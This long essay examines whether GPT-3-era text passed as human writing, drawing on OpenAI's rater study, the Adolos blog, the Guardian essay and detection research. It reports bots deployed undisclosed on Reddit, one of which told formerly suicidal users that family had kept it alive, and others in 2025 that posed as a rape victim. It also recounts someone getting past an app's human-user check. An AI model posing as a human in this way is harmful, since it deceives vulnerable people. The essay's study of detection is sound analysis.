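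The article's name for the new body, the "Christian Methodist denomination", was wrong too. Christianity Today gives it as the Global Methodist Church. The new body also did not form by 2020, as GPT-3 had written it would. The United Methodist Church postponed its General Conference three times because of the pandemic, and ChurchLeaders' *After Years of Loud Debate, Conservatives Quietly Split From United Methodist Church* reported that the conservatives set a launch date of 1 May 2022 without waiting for the vote.

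Some of the article is close to the truth. GPT-3 wrote that the church had 12.5 million members, and news reports at the time put the figure at 13 million. GPT-3 also credited the *Washington Post*, as the real Newser article did, but it had no *Post* story to draw on and must have been following the usual form of a Newser summary.

The article is specific, with dates, a percentage, names and a sequence of events, and anyone with a search engine could have found the error about 1968 in a minute. The raters did not check because the organisers had told them not to. The ban was reasonable, since searching for the title would have led straight to the original on Newser and turned the quiz into a test of search skills. But it also meant that a false statement counted against GPT-3 only if a rater happened to know better or noticed a contradiction, so the 12% measures how the article sounded.

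### The article that fooled fewest

Even for the GPT-3 article they found easiest to identify, raters were right only 61% of the time. The article was titled "Star's Tux Promise Draws Megyn Kelly's Sarcasm", and according to its subtitle, the actor Joaquin Phoenix had "pledged to not change for each awards event".

The designer Stella McCartney announced in a post, quoted by CNN (2020), that Phoenix had decided to wear one tuxedo to every ceremony of the season to reduce waste. The television presenter Megyn Kelly mocked this on Twitter, writing "Oh the sacrifice! Just ONE tuxedo! Spare us," according to Entertainment Tonight's *Megyn Kelly Drags Joaquin Phoenix for Wearing the Same Tuxedo*.

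In GPT-3's article, "not change" means not changing as a person. Phoenix once appeared at the Golden Globes wearing a paper bag over his head with a message about being a shape-shifter on it, and promised not to change to fit into Hollywood. Kelly then brings this up on *The Tonight Show* and says "You can change your mind" three times in a row. In reply, Phoenix goes back and forth about whether to wear a tuxedo to "this thing".

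Brown and colleagues list factual errors, repetition, non sequiturs and odd phrasing as possible signs of a machine author, and the Phoenix article has all of them. The Methodist article also has plenty of errors, but it keeps the tone of a news report. Two articles can't establish a rule, but they suggest that raters reacted more to how a story read than to whether it could be true. The Phoenix article may have done as well as it did because most of its nonsense is in quotations, and readers expect celebrities to talk like that.

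### Turing's 70%

Since 52% is lower than the 70% in Turing's forecast, it is tempting to say that GPT-3 did better than Turing predicted.

By that reasoning, nearly every model in the experiment passed the Turing test. Readers were 61% accurate at telling the 350-million-parameter model's articles from human ones, and that model had less than a quarter of GPT-2's parameters. Nobody thinks it could have kept up a five-minute conversation with a suspicious stranger.

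The two percentages are hard to compare partly because they measure different tasks. Turing's interrogator compares two partners and has to choose between them, which is easier than what OpenAI's raters did. They judged one article at a time and could answer "I don't know". Under the model psychologists normally use for such judgements, an unbiased judge who picks correctly between two candidates 70% of the time would label single items correctly about 64% of the time. But raters' accuracy was below 64% even for the 350-million-parameter model, so converting the figures does not fix the comparison.

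The main difference is that Turing's 70% applies after questioning, and no rater could ask GPT-3 anything. An interrogator could have asked which side was leaving the church in the Methodist article. GPT-3 might have answered correctly, since the answer was in the subtitle, but it would then have had trouble explaining the rest of its story. The interrogator could also have changed the subject, leaving GPT-3 with no headline to work from. Even if raters' accuracy had been exactly 50%, a reading test couldn't establish how GPT-3 would have done under questioning.

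### What OpenAI claimed

Brown and colleagues were more careful than many of the people who quoted them. They wrote that human detection of GPT-3 was "close to chance", and that people found much of its text difficult to distinguish from authentic human content. They explained in a footnote that they wanted to know how well an average person on the internet could identify generated text. They expected that detection software might do better. They did not mention the Turing test in their account of the experiment.

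Their results support those claims. Paid online workers in the US, who could not look anything up, could barely tell GPT-3's short news articles from real ones, even though nobody had selected its best articles. This was important to anyone worried about fake news in 2020, and Brown and colleagues called it a "concerning milestone" in their discussion of misuse. Someone scrolling through headlines is likely to be less careful than a rater asked to look for machine-written text.

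"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also suggests that success with news articles is probably correlated with the quality of GPT-3's writing in general. That may be true, but the short news summary suits a language model. It follows a fixed pattern, a person has already chosen the subject and written the headline, and readers expect facts they have not heard before. The experiment did not test whether raters would have done as badly with a personal letter or a short story.

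### Credible and human are different verdicts

Brown and colleagues cite similar research on GPT-2 that has a weakness their own experiment avoids. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, concluded that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing" machine text from human text. Brundage worked at OpenAI, which gave the researchers early access to the model. In the summer of 2019 they gave GPT-2 the first one or two sentences of a *New York Times* story about a North Korean cargo ship that the United States had seized. For each of three sizes of GPT-2, about 500 people on Mechanical Turk then read either one of the resulting stories or the original.

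People found the smallest model's stories much less credible than the *Times* story. According to Kreps and colleagues' summary, people rated the two larger models' stories about as credible as the original, and one of them more so.

The study, however, asked readers whether the story was credible, and the questionnaire in its *Appendix* (2020) did not ask who had written it. A reader can find a story credible while suspecting that a program wrote it, and can find a human tabloid story ridiculous. The researchers had also removed the least convincing outputs by hand, to imitate a propagandist with time to choose. Some of the remaining stories were still odd. In one by the smallest model, a real congressman chairs a "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee", which does not exist.

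In a second experiment, on immigration news, the stories did little to change readers' opinions. The finding most relevant to GPT-3 is that readers could notice grammatical or factual errors in a machine's story and still conclude that it was authentic, as Kreps and McCain wrote in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*. People forgive mistakes in the news, presumably because human reporters make them too. If so, some of OpenAI's raters may have noticed something wrong with the Methodist article and blamed a careless journalist.

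## GPT-3 posts that readers took for human

OpenAI's raters knew that a machine had written some of the articles they read, but most readers in the best-known cases of 2020 did not. Those cases are the main support for the claim that readers took GPT-3's text for human. How much they show about GPT-3 depends on who chose the subject, who edited the text, who read it, and how people learned that GPT-3 had written it.

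### The Adolos blog

In July 2020 Liam Porr, a computer science student at the University of California, Berkeley, started a blog under the pen name Adolos. Porr had no access to GPT-3 and sent prompts to a PhD student who did. For each post Porr wrote the headline and introduction, added a photo and published the best of several completions. Business Insider reported that Porr chose productivity and self-help because GPT-3 was good at "pretty language" and bad at logic. Porr edited little, fixing some grammar and a few errors that would have revealed that a machine wrote the posts, such as a Bob Dylan quotation that GPT-3 had credited to Emerson.

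The first post, "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking", reached first place on Hacker News, with 198 points and 71 comments. Porr (2020) revealed the experiment on 3 August in "What I would do with GPT-3 if I had no ethics", a post on the blog, which was later called *Nothing but Words*. By then the blog had about 26,000 views and 60 subscribers. TechTalks gives the period as one week, while Business Insider describes more than two weeks of near-daily posts.

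The votes are weaker evidence about GPT-3's writing than they seem. TechTalks counted 22 threads in the discussion, only one of which approved of the article's points. In most of the others, people compared their own troubles with procrastination or argued about the title, which Porr had written. His title might have started a similar discussion with any passable article beneath it.

TechTalks thought the other articles it checked on the blog were visibly worse than the famous post, and few people shared them. In one, the narrator describes a friend's time at a Marines boot camp and later recalls having been there too. In the blog's archive, the posts from the last week before the reveal have between one and six likes each. So Porr chose among GPT-3's completions, Hacker News voters then chose among Porr's posts, and the press wrote about the post they chose.

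Some readers did suspect a machine. "This is either something written by GPT-3, or the human equivalent," one commenter wrote, and others named GPT-3 too, though a few may have been joking. Readers downvoted the accusation. One called it unfair, and another asked the commenter to be civil and give reasons. According to dang, a Hacker News moderator, telling people they sound like a text generator had long been a standard insult on the internet. So anyone who voiced a suspicion risked looking rude. Only one person contacted Porr directly to ask.

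After Porr revealed that GPT-3 had written the post, one reader quoted by TechTalks wondered whether Porr's real experiment was to write it by hand, credit GPT-3 and watch the debate.

### What silence can prove

A machine-written text goes *unnoticed* when people come across it in ordinary circumstances and few or none of them point out that a machine wrote it. Nobody asks them whether a machine wrote it, so a reader who had doubts may have closed the page without mentioning them. The Loop remarked in its report on Porr's blog that most people don't look for signs of fakery.

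Some rough arithmetic shows how little the silence establishes. If N people read a text, a share s of them suspect a machine, and a share r of those say so, the expected number of reports is

N × s × r

Business Insider wrote that only a handful of people had voiced suspicions. If that means five people out of 26,000 readers, the share who were suspicious depends on how many of them spoke up. It is 0.02% if all of them did, about 2% if one in 100 did, and 19% if one in 1,000 did. The 71 comments amount to about one for every 370 views. If suspicious readers spoke up at that rate, the five would represent about 1,800 people, or 7% of the audience. These estimates are crude, since views are not the same as readers and people who suspect a hoax may be more likely to comment than others. But so few public suspicions are consistent with almost any level of private suspicion from none to a fifth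 of readers.

### Why a careful reader would also have said "human"

Even a reader who stopped to think and noticed something off had good reason in 2020 to assume a human author, because machine-written texts were still rare. How likely an odd text is to come from a machine depends on how odd it is and on how common machine-written texts are.

Suppose machines write 1 in 10,000 posts, and oddities such as repetition and circular advice appear in 40% of machine-written posts and 2% of human ones. A million posts then include 100 by machines, of which 40 have the oddities, and 999,900 by people, of which 19,998 have them. The probability that a machine wrote a given odd post is therefore 40 out of 20,038, or about 0.2%, even though the oddities are 20 times more likely in a machine-written post.

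Now suppose that machines write half the posts. Of a million posts, 200,000 odd ones come from machines and 10,000 from people, and the probability rises to about 95%. The text and its oddities are the same, and only the reader's starting point has moved. In general, if π is the share of posts that machines write and L is how many times likelier the oddities are from a machine, the probability that an odd post is a machine's is

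Lπ / (Lπ + 1 − π)

In the first case, a reader who called every odd post machine-written would be wrong about 499 times in 500. The people who voted down the suspicious commenter were defending good manners, but such accusations were also unlikely to be right.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration. In July 2020 only approved applicants could use GPT-3, so it probably wrote a tiny share of the posts on most of the web. Regular visitors to Hacker News had seen GPT-3 samples for weeks and might reasonably have started with a higher figure, which would explain why the few who suspected a machine could name it. If they started at 1 in 500, the same oddities would raise the probability that a machine wrote the post to about 4%.

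The factor of 20 may be too high. The suspicious commenter conceded that people write like this too, by adding "or the human equivalent". In *AI generated productivity blog reaches top of hacker news*, a discussion on a forum for Mac users, one member found the post not much different from the usual output of productivity YouTubers. If the oddities are only five times likelier in a machine's post than in a person's, the probability that a machine wrote an odd post is 0.05% when machine posts are rare and 83% when they are as common as human ones.

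This is why "unnoticed" is a much weaker claim than "indistinguishable". A text is indistinguishable to a group of judges only if L is close to 1 for everything they can pick up on, so that they are still guessing when half the texts come from machines. A text can go unnoticed with L at 20. Even at L = 1,000, a reader who started with a 1 in 10,000 chance that a machine wrote the text would raise that to only about 9%. In a quiz like OpenAI's, where machines wrote half the articles, a rater could be almost certain that a machine wrote a text that a sensible reader would let pass on a blog.

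### The Reddit account that typed too fast

A different kind of evidence exposed thegentlemetre, an account that used GPT-3 to answer questions on AskReddit, a section of Reddit with over 30 million users, for more than a week in the autumn of 2020. This was a harder test for GPT-3 than Porr's blog because strangers chose the questions and the account posted about once a minute, too fast for anyone to pick the best of several answers.

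The answers varied in quality. Gizmodo quotes a reply to a question about keeping up with the Joneses that begins, "There is no such thing as Jones, there are only humans." But others were popular, most of all a story about a colony of people living in elevator shafts. Gizmodo found many threads in which users chatted with the account, seemingly unaware that it was a bot, but also "plenty of other circumstances" in which users called it one. The Independent's report that the account posted for more than a week before anyone realised is therefore too strong.

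The speed of the posts set off the investigation. The Independent quotes a Reddit user who asked how anyone could write so many "large, deep posts so rapidly". The software engineer Philip Winston followed this up, thought the posts resembled GPT-3's output, and took the theory to a Reddit forum about the model. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) reports that a member there, Wiskkey, noticed that the answers had the same structure as those from Philosopher AI, an app built on GPT-3. An answer about the monster Cthulhu contained the stray label "Phil. AI:". The app's developer, Murat Ayfer, confirmed the source and blocked the bot. Ayfer told Gizmodo that someone had reverse-engineered the iPhone version to get round its check for human users.

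The formula for odd posts also applies here. Many people write clumsily, so clumsy prose should barely raise a reader's estimate that an account is a machine. But one of this account's longer answers runs to about 200 words, and most people type around 40 words a minute, so hardly any human account could post such answers minute after minute. If posting at that rate is 100,000 times more likely from a machine than from a person, a reader who first put the chance of a machine at 1 in 10,000 should raise it to about 91%. Winston also knew what GPT-3's writing looked like, which most AskReddit users did not.

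Reddit users could have questioned the account, as Turing's interrogator would have done, but those who suspected nothing had no reason to. After Ayfer's fix, the account posted a few one-line replies, and Gizmodo guessed that its owner was now typing them by hand. When a user said the bot would do worse on a forum for adults, the account replied, "You're probably right."

### Readers who were told

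Commentators often mention the *Guardian* essay of September 2020 alongside these cases, but the newspaper disclosed in the headline that a robot had written it. Readers could still misjudge how much of it the robot had written.

Tobitt (2020), in *Guardian opinion editor was 'blown away' by AI-written comment piece*, interviewed Amana Fontanella-Khan, the editor at the paper's US edition who commissioned the piece. She worked with Porr, who ran a prompt that supplied an introduction and asked for about 500 words in simple language on why humans have nothing to fear from AI. Fontanella-Khan combined the parts of the eight essays she found most thought-provoking. TechTalks' *The Guardian's GPT-3-written article misleads readers about AI. Here's why* (2020) put the result at a little over 1,100 words out of some 4,000, so nearly three quarters of GPT-3's output was discarded. The editors also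 cut lines and moved paragraphs around.

Humans wrote some of the essay's best-known lines. The introduction they gave GPT-3 included the sentence "I am here to convince you not to worry", which appears in the opening of the published essay. Laura Smith quoted it in *California Magazine* the following year as the words of the "robotic author".

The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) objected that without the eight originals nobody could tell whether GPT-3 or the editors deserved the credit. The science writer Martin Robbins compared the method to pasting together lines from spam emails and claiming that the spammers had composed *Hamlet*. Fontanella-Khan defended the editing by saying that one essay alone would have lost the variety of the others, that printing all eight would have been too much, and that editors always pull the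 best arguments out of a writer's draft. That fairly describes how opinion pages work, but few contributors send in eight drafts. She also called the piece representative of "the best outputs" of GPT-3, a much smaller claim than the one in the headline.

In July 2020 the programmer Manuel Araoz published a blog post about GPT-3 that described posting the model's text on a bitcoin forum, where members were impressed. Araoz waited until the end of the post to disclose that the experiment had never happened and that GPT-3 had written the article. Araoz had given the model a short biography, a title, some tags and a two-sentence summary, run the prompt fewer than ten times until the style seemed right, and then changed only the spacing and formatting.

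Many readers were no doubt surprised, but the article contains clues. It refers to a table "below" and to screenshots, none of which exist. Nobody knows how many readers noticed these clues before they reached the confession, or how many stopped reading earlier. Porr thought the confession was what made Araoz's post interesting, and Adolos had to keep readers interested without one.

### Deception in ordinary conditions

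People who worry about propaganda or fraud can fairly answer that ordinary conditions are the ones that matter, since liars don't warn their audience that half of what follows is false. If readers seldom suspect a machine, even a text with many flaws can mislead them, whether or not an alert judge could have caught it.

One of thegentlemetre's most disturbing answers was to a request for advice from formerly suicidal Reddit users. The bot replied that parents, teachers and friends had kept it alive. According to The Next Web, the answer received 157 upvotes and some heartfelt replies. The people who wrote those replies were deceived about something important, regardless of how a panel of raters would have judged the prose. In 2025, 404 Media reported that researchers who said they were from the University of Zurich had secretly run AI bots in a Reddit debating forum for several months. The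 bots made more than a thousand comments, sometimes posing as a rape victim or a worker at a domestic violence shelter.

The 2020 cases are in one way better evidence about deception than OpenAI's quiz, because people came across the text in their ordinary reading, without warning. But whether a text fools readers depends on their expectations too, and those can change while the text stays the same. The moderator dang predicted that undisclosed GPT-3 comments would lead people to read more closely and to accuse one another more often.

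*Content authored by ChatGPT front pages* describes how, some years later, another machine-written article, about the economics of online creators, reached the front page of Hacker News. One user said the prose was stilted, repetitive and oddly like an AI's. Another ran it through a detector, and the person who had posted it admitted that ChatGPT had written it.

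## Why vague prose conceals a machine author

Porr chose productivity and self-help for the Adolos blog because they suited a model that was better at "pretty language" than at logic. Porr's archive for July 2020 keeps to these subjects, with titles such as "The reading habits of successful people", "The link between exercise and productivity" and "What I learned from trying to be too productive". Posts like these rarely make claims that a reader could disprove, so readers have few chances to notice that a machine wrote them. In a Turing test the interrogator picks the subject, and few interrogators would ask only for motivational advice.

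### Few claims that a reader could check

Vague prose is fluent, on-topic text that makes few checkable claims, which are statements a reader could find to be false, inconsistent or impossible. An example is "Good habits take time." The sentence "I wrote the book in eleven weeks, before work, in a flat with no heating" does make checkable claims, because a reader might know that the writer was abroad that year, or find a warm radiator mentioned forty pages later.

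A specific text can be as fluent as a vague one, because fluency depends on grammar and idiom. GPT-3's article about Joaquin Phoenix's tuxedo was mostly fluent but full of nonsense that a reader could check. A text can also stay on topic without being vague. A recipe, for example, stays on topic and makes a claim in almost every line.

Vague prose can be incoherent without looking it, because vague sentences seldom contradict each other outright. If a self-help post tells readers to trust their instincts and, three paragraphs later, to question their first reaction, most will suppose that the two pieces of advice apply on different occasions. A news report that puts a meeting on Tuesday and later on Thursday, by contrast, must be wrong about at least one of the days. Porr admitted, in a passage that TechTalks quotes, that the posts had "traces of illogic" and trouble staying on topic.

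### What a reader could catch in the Adolos post

The post that reached the top of Hacker News opens by suggesting that "maybe we need to think less" and that people can work better when they "tune out" the external world. Digital Souls' *Was this post written by a machine?* quotes its first three sentences, which contain "maybe", "I believe", "sometimes" and "at times". Their central claim is that thoughts can sometimes get in the way of creative work, which a reader could refute only by showing that thoughts never do.

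Digital Souls credits the sentences to "Liam Porr/GPT-3", but Porr wrote the introductions, so the sentences may be entirely Porr's. If so, most readers went from a person's prose to a machine's without commenting on the change. Porr would also have set the hedged tone, and a model that continues text tends to keep the tone it starts with.

The Verge's *A college student used GPT-3 to write fake blog posts* (2020) quotes a later passage of the post, which defines "Over-Thinking (OT)" as an effort to think of things that another person has already worked out. The post adds that this usually leads to ideas that are "impractical, impossible, or even stupid". An attentive reader could notice that overthinking doesn't mean that, and that an idea somebody has already thought through should be less likely than a new one to turn out impossible. But writers may define a term as they like, and "usually"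 allows for exceptions. The Verge's reporter hoped they would have recognized the passage as machine-written, but acknowledged that there is "a lot of not-great writing" online.

When a statement is vague enough, readers fill it in from their own experience, and what they add makes sense because a person thought of it. One Hacker News reader restated the post's definition as advice to leave solved problems alone and think only about new ones, then sensibly objected that a person would need to know what others had already worked out, and would otherwise end up reinventing it. The reader was arguing with their own idea, which was better than the post's. Another reader made fun of the post's advice that the best way to get into the habit of creative thinking is "to just do it", and someone else defended the advice with an example from programming.

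Another post on the blog did contain a claim that readers could check. TechTalks noticed a paragraph that begins "Since I've started this blog I've overcome one plateau after another," though readers could see from the archive that the blog was a few weeks old at most. TechTalks took the sentence as a sign of human intervention because GPT-3 had no information about where its text would appear. That may be right, but bloggers often write such sentences, and a model trained on their posts could produce one without any information about this blog. The misattributed Bob Dylan quotation was also checkable, but Porr had corrected it before publishing.

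### How the number of claims matters

Suppose that every checkable claim in a text has the same chance e of exposing the writer as a machine, and that the claims are independent of one another. A text with n claims then goes unexposed with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 5%, a text with 3 claims survives 86% of the time and a text with 30 claims survives 21% of the time. Other values of e give the same pattern:

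| Chance that one claim exposes the writer | 3 claims | 10 claims | 30 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 20% | 51% | 11% | 0.1% |

The numbers are only illustrative, since Porr did not count the claims in the posts or the errors in them. A mistake exposes the model only if the reader concludes that a machine made it, and people misattribute quotations too. So e should be well below the model's error rate.

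When e is small, the probability is close to exp(−ne), so it depends only on the product ne. For 30 claims to survive as often as 3 claims do at a 5% risk each, the risk per claim has to fall about tenfold, to 0.5%. Choosing a genre with a tenth of the claims was much easier for Porr than waiting for a model that was ten times more reliable.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because errors tend to cluster. A model that misreads the situation in its first paragraph will keep getting it wrong. Suppose that half of a model's texts contain nothing that could expose the model, while in the other half each claim has a 10% chance of doing so. The average chance per claim is still 5%, but a text with 30 claims now goes undetected 52% of the time instead of 21%. Someone who reads several completions before publishing can also choose one from the clean half. On the other hand, a reader who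 is uneasy about one sentence will look harder at the next, which makes detection more likely.

### Babbling

The economist Robin Hanson described this kind of prose in *Better Babblers*, a 2017 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson treats knowing how to write as knowing which words go with which. A program can get much of the low-order knowledge, about single words, pairs and triples, by counting. GPT-3's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, few enough for a training set of hundreds of billions of tokens to cover the common ones many times over. It also allows 125 trillion triples, most of which never occur in the data, so beyond that point counting isn't enough and a program has to generalise. Hanson contrasts low-order knowledge with "deep" structures of concepts, which do not reduce well to patterns among a few words.

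Hanson uses "babbling" to mean a style that relies mostly on low-order patterns, and finds it in small talk, inspirational TED talks and public intellectuals' remarks on quantum mechanics. Babbling has some meaning, but an ignorant audience often overestimates the understanding behind it. After 18 years of grading essays, Hanson thought the median student mostly learns which words belong together. Hanson also remarked that the chatbots of 2017 fooled people best when they stuck to babbling.

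The description fits the Adolos posts better than it fits GPT-3. The model worked from far more than the last two or three words, so its patterns were hardly of low order. TechTalks read the overthinking post with suspicion and still found that it stayed on topic throughout. Hanson's point about audiences holds whatever order of pattern produced the text.

Hanson used exam questions to tell babble from understanding. Most students get a question wrong when the right answer differs from the one that word patterns suggest. A machine that fails such a question therefore looks like a typical student, so an interrogator needs questions that nearly everyone can answer.

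Hanson expected that people would start to avoid any style that machines could manage, and that some would develop very distinctive personal ones. But a 2020 episode suggests that a personal style gives little protection against imitation. Mind Matters (2020) retells a *New York Times* story in which a programmer had GPT-3 write about creativity in the style of the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman, who agreed that the result sounded right. The paragraph calls creative expression "a natural byproduct of growing up in a diverse world", which many psychologists could have written, and its subject is close to Porr's, but few raters could have judged the likeness better than Kaufman.

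### Specific claims that nobody checks

A machine can also make many specific claims without being detected if its readers don't check them. Let w be the chance that a claim is wrong, and c the chance that the reader notices a wrong claim and blames a machine. Then e = w × c. If a model gets half its claims wrong and its readers catch one error in a hundred, e is 0.5%, and a text with 30 claims goes undetected 86% of the time, about as often as the vague text with 3 claims. If the readers caught every error, the text with 30 claims would go undetected less than once in a billion attempts.

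GPT-3's Methodist article, with its wrong dates and names, got past raters in this way when they were not allowed to look anything up. SCIgen, an older and much simpler program, did the same. MIT students wrote it in 2005 to produce nonsense computer science papers. According to MIT CSAIL's *How a fake-paper generator tricked scientific journals, 20 years later*, its sentences appeared "sensible at first glance". Unlike self-help, a scientific paper can be checked on nearly every line, so someone at the journals that accepted its papers must have skipped the checking.

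Readers who skim can miss the errors in machine-written prose. Constantin (2019), in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, skimmed the GPT-2 samples that OpenAI had published, then read them closely. When Constantin skimmed, a news story about unicorns read like a real press release and a fantasy scene like a real novel. Reading closely, Constantin found unicorns with one horn in one sentence and four in the next, a morning that turned to dusk, and a human brain with a volume of one and a half cubic centimetres. Constantin concluded that OpenAI had built something that could "pass the Turing test against humans on autopilot".

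None of those samples is vague. In the model's terms, n and w were both high, but Constantin's inattention kept c close to zero. That inattention varied with the subject. A sample about Spanish history, which interested Constantin, was obviously absurd, while one about video games, which did not, seemed unobjectionable. Constantin attributes this partly to good manners, since readers who can't follow a paragraph normally assume the fault is their own and take the author's word for it. Constantin suggests that in a world with many text generators, it would be wiser to treat such a paragraph as if one had never read it.

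This is one person's report about samples that OpenAI selected, and a commenter on the post found GPT-2 "obviously internally incoherent" in a way that online writing rarely is. Concentration may also help less than Constantin hoped, since reading more slowly did not help OpenAI's raters identify GPT-3's 500-word articles. GPT-3 made fewer blunders like GPT-2's four-horned unicorns, so a careful reader without a search engine had fewer errors to find.

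In August 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, called GPT-3 "a fluent spouter of bullshit" and argued that its syntax was perfect but that it had only the dimmest sense of what its words meant. A bloviator talks at length and says little, which is a fair description of the Adolos posts. But it doesn't describe what GPT-3 wrote for Marcus and Davis, which included the short, definite and false claim that a teaspoon of grape juice in a glass of cranberry juice kills the person who drinks it.

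"Bullshit" is a better word. In the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account, a liar wants to hide the truth, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. Marcus and Davis quote their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay, who compared the model to an improvising actor who never breaks character and knows the world only from books. They also attribute the fatal juice to the wording of the prompt, in which a thirsty person with a cold can't smell the drink and drinks it anyway. Such a person usually dies in a story, so the completion continues the story rather well, and its only error is about juice.

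Their charge doesn't by itself show that GPT-3 would fail a Turing test, because people also bloviate without being taken for machines. A defender of GPT-3 should worry instead that a human bluffer still knows grape juice is harmless and will say so when asked.

### One genre and every genre

The blog's success is decent evidence that GPT-3 could imitate self-help posts when Porr chose the best ones. To pass the Turing test, GPT-3 would have to write text that readers couldn't tell from a person's in any genre an interrogator might ask for, and success in the least demanding genre is weak evidence of that.

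Suppose, with invented figures, that readers who know a machine may be involved judge correctly whether a machine wrote a text 50% of the time for self-help posts, 55% for news summaries, and 90% for directions across a town. Someone who wants to fool readers will publish self-help and can truthfully report that readers did no better than chance. An interrogator who wants to catch the machine will ask for directions. The average of 65% helps neither of them. The organisers of the first Loebner contest favoured the programs by limiting each one to a single topic.

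Questions also make vague prose less vague. If someone writes that reading changed their life, an interrogator can ask which book did it, what was in it, and who recommended it. Each answer adds a claim, which raises n, and the interrogator can steer towards books they have read, which raises c. A human self-help author can usually answer such questions, but Porr's readers saw only the posts, not answers to questions like these.

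Constantin noticed something similar among people. Job applicants all seemed bright in conversation, but most could not solve a simple mathematical problem, and those who could had seemed no brighter than the rest. Several commenters replied that they can learn a good deal about a person's intelligence from a few minutes' talk. Constantin, who avoids probing questions in friendly conversation for fear of causing discomfort, guessed that these commenters ask them. If that is right, polite talk hides differences between people for the same reason that it hides a machine, because nobody is trying to find anything out.

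### When human writing is just as vague

Much human writing makes no more checkable claims than the Adolos posts do. Hanson's examples come from students and celebrities, and one reply under Constantin's post put GPT-2 at about the level of the average article on Medium, a popular blogging site. If people in a genre write vaguely, a machine that writes vaguely is imitating them accurately, so it would be unfair to mark GPT-3 down for being no more precise than the authors it was copying.

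This objection is correct about the genre. TechTalks agreed that GPT-3 might automate a lot of online writing, but thought this reflected badly on the writing rather than well on the machine. That doesn't help a reader tell who wrote a post. It is also unclear whether GPT-3's typical self-help posts were indistinguishable from human ones, because Porr never mixed the two and asked readers to judge.

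Even a perfect imitation would have limited value as evidence, because a vague post reveals little about its writer. A good novelist and a bored intern might write the same 500 words on morning routines, and a reader could not tell from those words which of them could write a novel.

The opposite mistake is to treat specific answers as a sign of a person. In one game in Jones and Bergen (2025), *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, an interrogator was 85% confident that a partner was human because "they gave specific answers instead of more vague answers". The partner was one of Meta's Llama models, and the vaguer one was the human. That model fooled students in only about a quarter of its games, so judging by specificity may have worked for others. But this interrogator seems to have relied on specificity alone. A specific answer helps only if somebody checks it, and people typing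 quick replies to a stranger are often vague.

### Stories, verse and code

GPT-3's best work in 2020 was neither self-help nor vague. Gwern Branwen, whose success rate with GPT-3 Dale cites, published a large collection of the model's fiction and poetry, including literary parodies, and called the samples "creative, witty, deep, meta, and often beautiful". They are evidence against the claim that GPT-3 could only babble. Parody in particular requires getting specific things about another author right, and a reader who knows the original can tell at once when the imitation gets them wrong.

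Fiction and poetry still help hide a machine author in some ways. Readers can't check most of a story against outside facts, since an invented character's birthday is wrong only if it contradicts another page. Poetry is even harder to check, because many readers of modern verse expect not to follow it and will credit an odd line to the poet's depth. Constantin suspected that GPT-2 already matched the free-associating side of poetry. Its continuations of Allen Ginsberg's "Howl" sounded like Ginsberg, but one has the monstrous god Moloch crying out for justice, which turns the poem's villain into something like a hero. Only a reader who remembers what Ginsberg thought of Moloch will notice the problem.

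Vagueness can't hide errors in code, because a program either runs or it doesn't. Branwen reports that the developer Sharif Shameem got GPT-3 to write working parts of web pages from descriptions such as five buttons, each with a random colour and a number between 1 and 10. The results often worked at once, and others needed only minor fixes. This is the strongest counterexample to the idea that GPT-3 succeeded only where nobody could check it. But writing code would do little to help GPT-3 pass the Turing test, since few people can do it on request and an interrogator would hardly take it as a sign of a human author. The descriptions were also short and complete, so the model had to keep track of very little that wasn't in the prompt.

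Branwen also tried GPT-3 on a challenge from a story by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem about an "Electronic Bard", a machine that composes poems to order. A sceptical rival demands a poem about a haircut, in six rhymed lines, with every word beginning with the letter s. A reader can check every word of such a poem against the demand. Rhyme was one of GPT-3's weak points, which Branwen blamed on the way the software cuts words into tokens, leaving the model with little direct information about how they sound. A reader can hear that two lines don't rhyme without knowing anything about the world or looking anything up.

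## How well people spot machine text, and by what signs

Most machine prose has no flaw as obvious as a failed rhyme, so readers have to decide what to look for. Researchers have tested many groups of readers since 2019. Some groups did no better than chance, while a panel of five misjudged one of 300 articles. The studies used different models, texts and readers. In one experiment, two groups of readers judged the same 60 articles and scored about 52% and 94%.

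### Length, and how the software picks words

In an early study of this kind, *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues showed people the first 16 tokens of a passage and asked whether a person or a machine had written it. The researchers then doubled the length and asked again, up to 192 tokens, or about 140 words. Half the passages came from web pages and half from GPT-2.

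Mechanical Turk workers were right about 50% of the time even on full-length passages, and more than 70% of their "definitely" verdicts were "definitely human." The researchers then ran the same test with university students, after going through ten examples with them as a group. The students were right 71.4% of the time on full-length passages, and the best of them were right at least 85% of the time. The ten examples may not fully explain the higher accuracy, since the students may also have been more practised readers with less reason to hurry.

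The students' accuracy rose as they saw more text, whereas longer articles had not helped OpenAI's raters with GPT-3. GPT-2's extra sentences were more likely to contain a blunder. One of its passages called Atlanta the "information hub of the nation's capital". The students also mistook human text for machine text, often when web formatting had left stray characters in it.

How the software picked each word affected the students too. Ippolito and colleagues compared drawing from the whole vocabulary, nucleus sampling with a threshold of 96%, and a rule called top-k, which here allowed only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. They also trained software to do the same job as the students:

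| How the software chose each token | Students' accuracy | Software's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From the whole vocabulary | 71% | 79% |
| Nucleus sampling, P = 0.96 | 77% | 81% |
| From the 40 most likely tokens | 64% | 88% |

The machine text that people found hardest to spot was the easiest for software to detect. When a model picks from its whole vocabulary, it sometimes chooses a very unlikely word, and readers notice the odd phrase. Limiting each choice to the 40 most likely words prevents most of these oddities, but the text then uses common words too often. Under this limit, the 500 most common tokens made up about 80% of GPT-2's openings, while the same share of human-written openings included at least 1,100 different tokens. Software can easily detect this difference by counting word frequencies, which people don't do as they read.

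### GPT-3's stories, news and recipes

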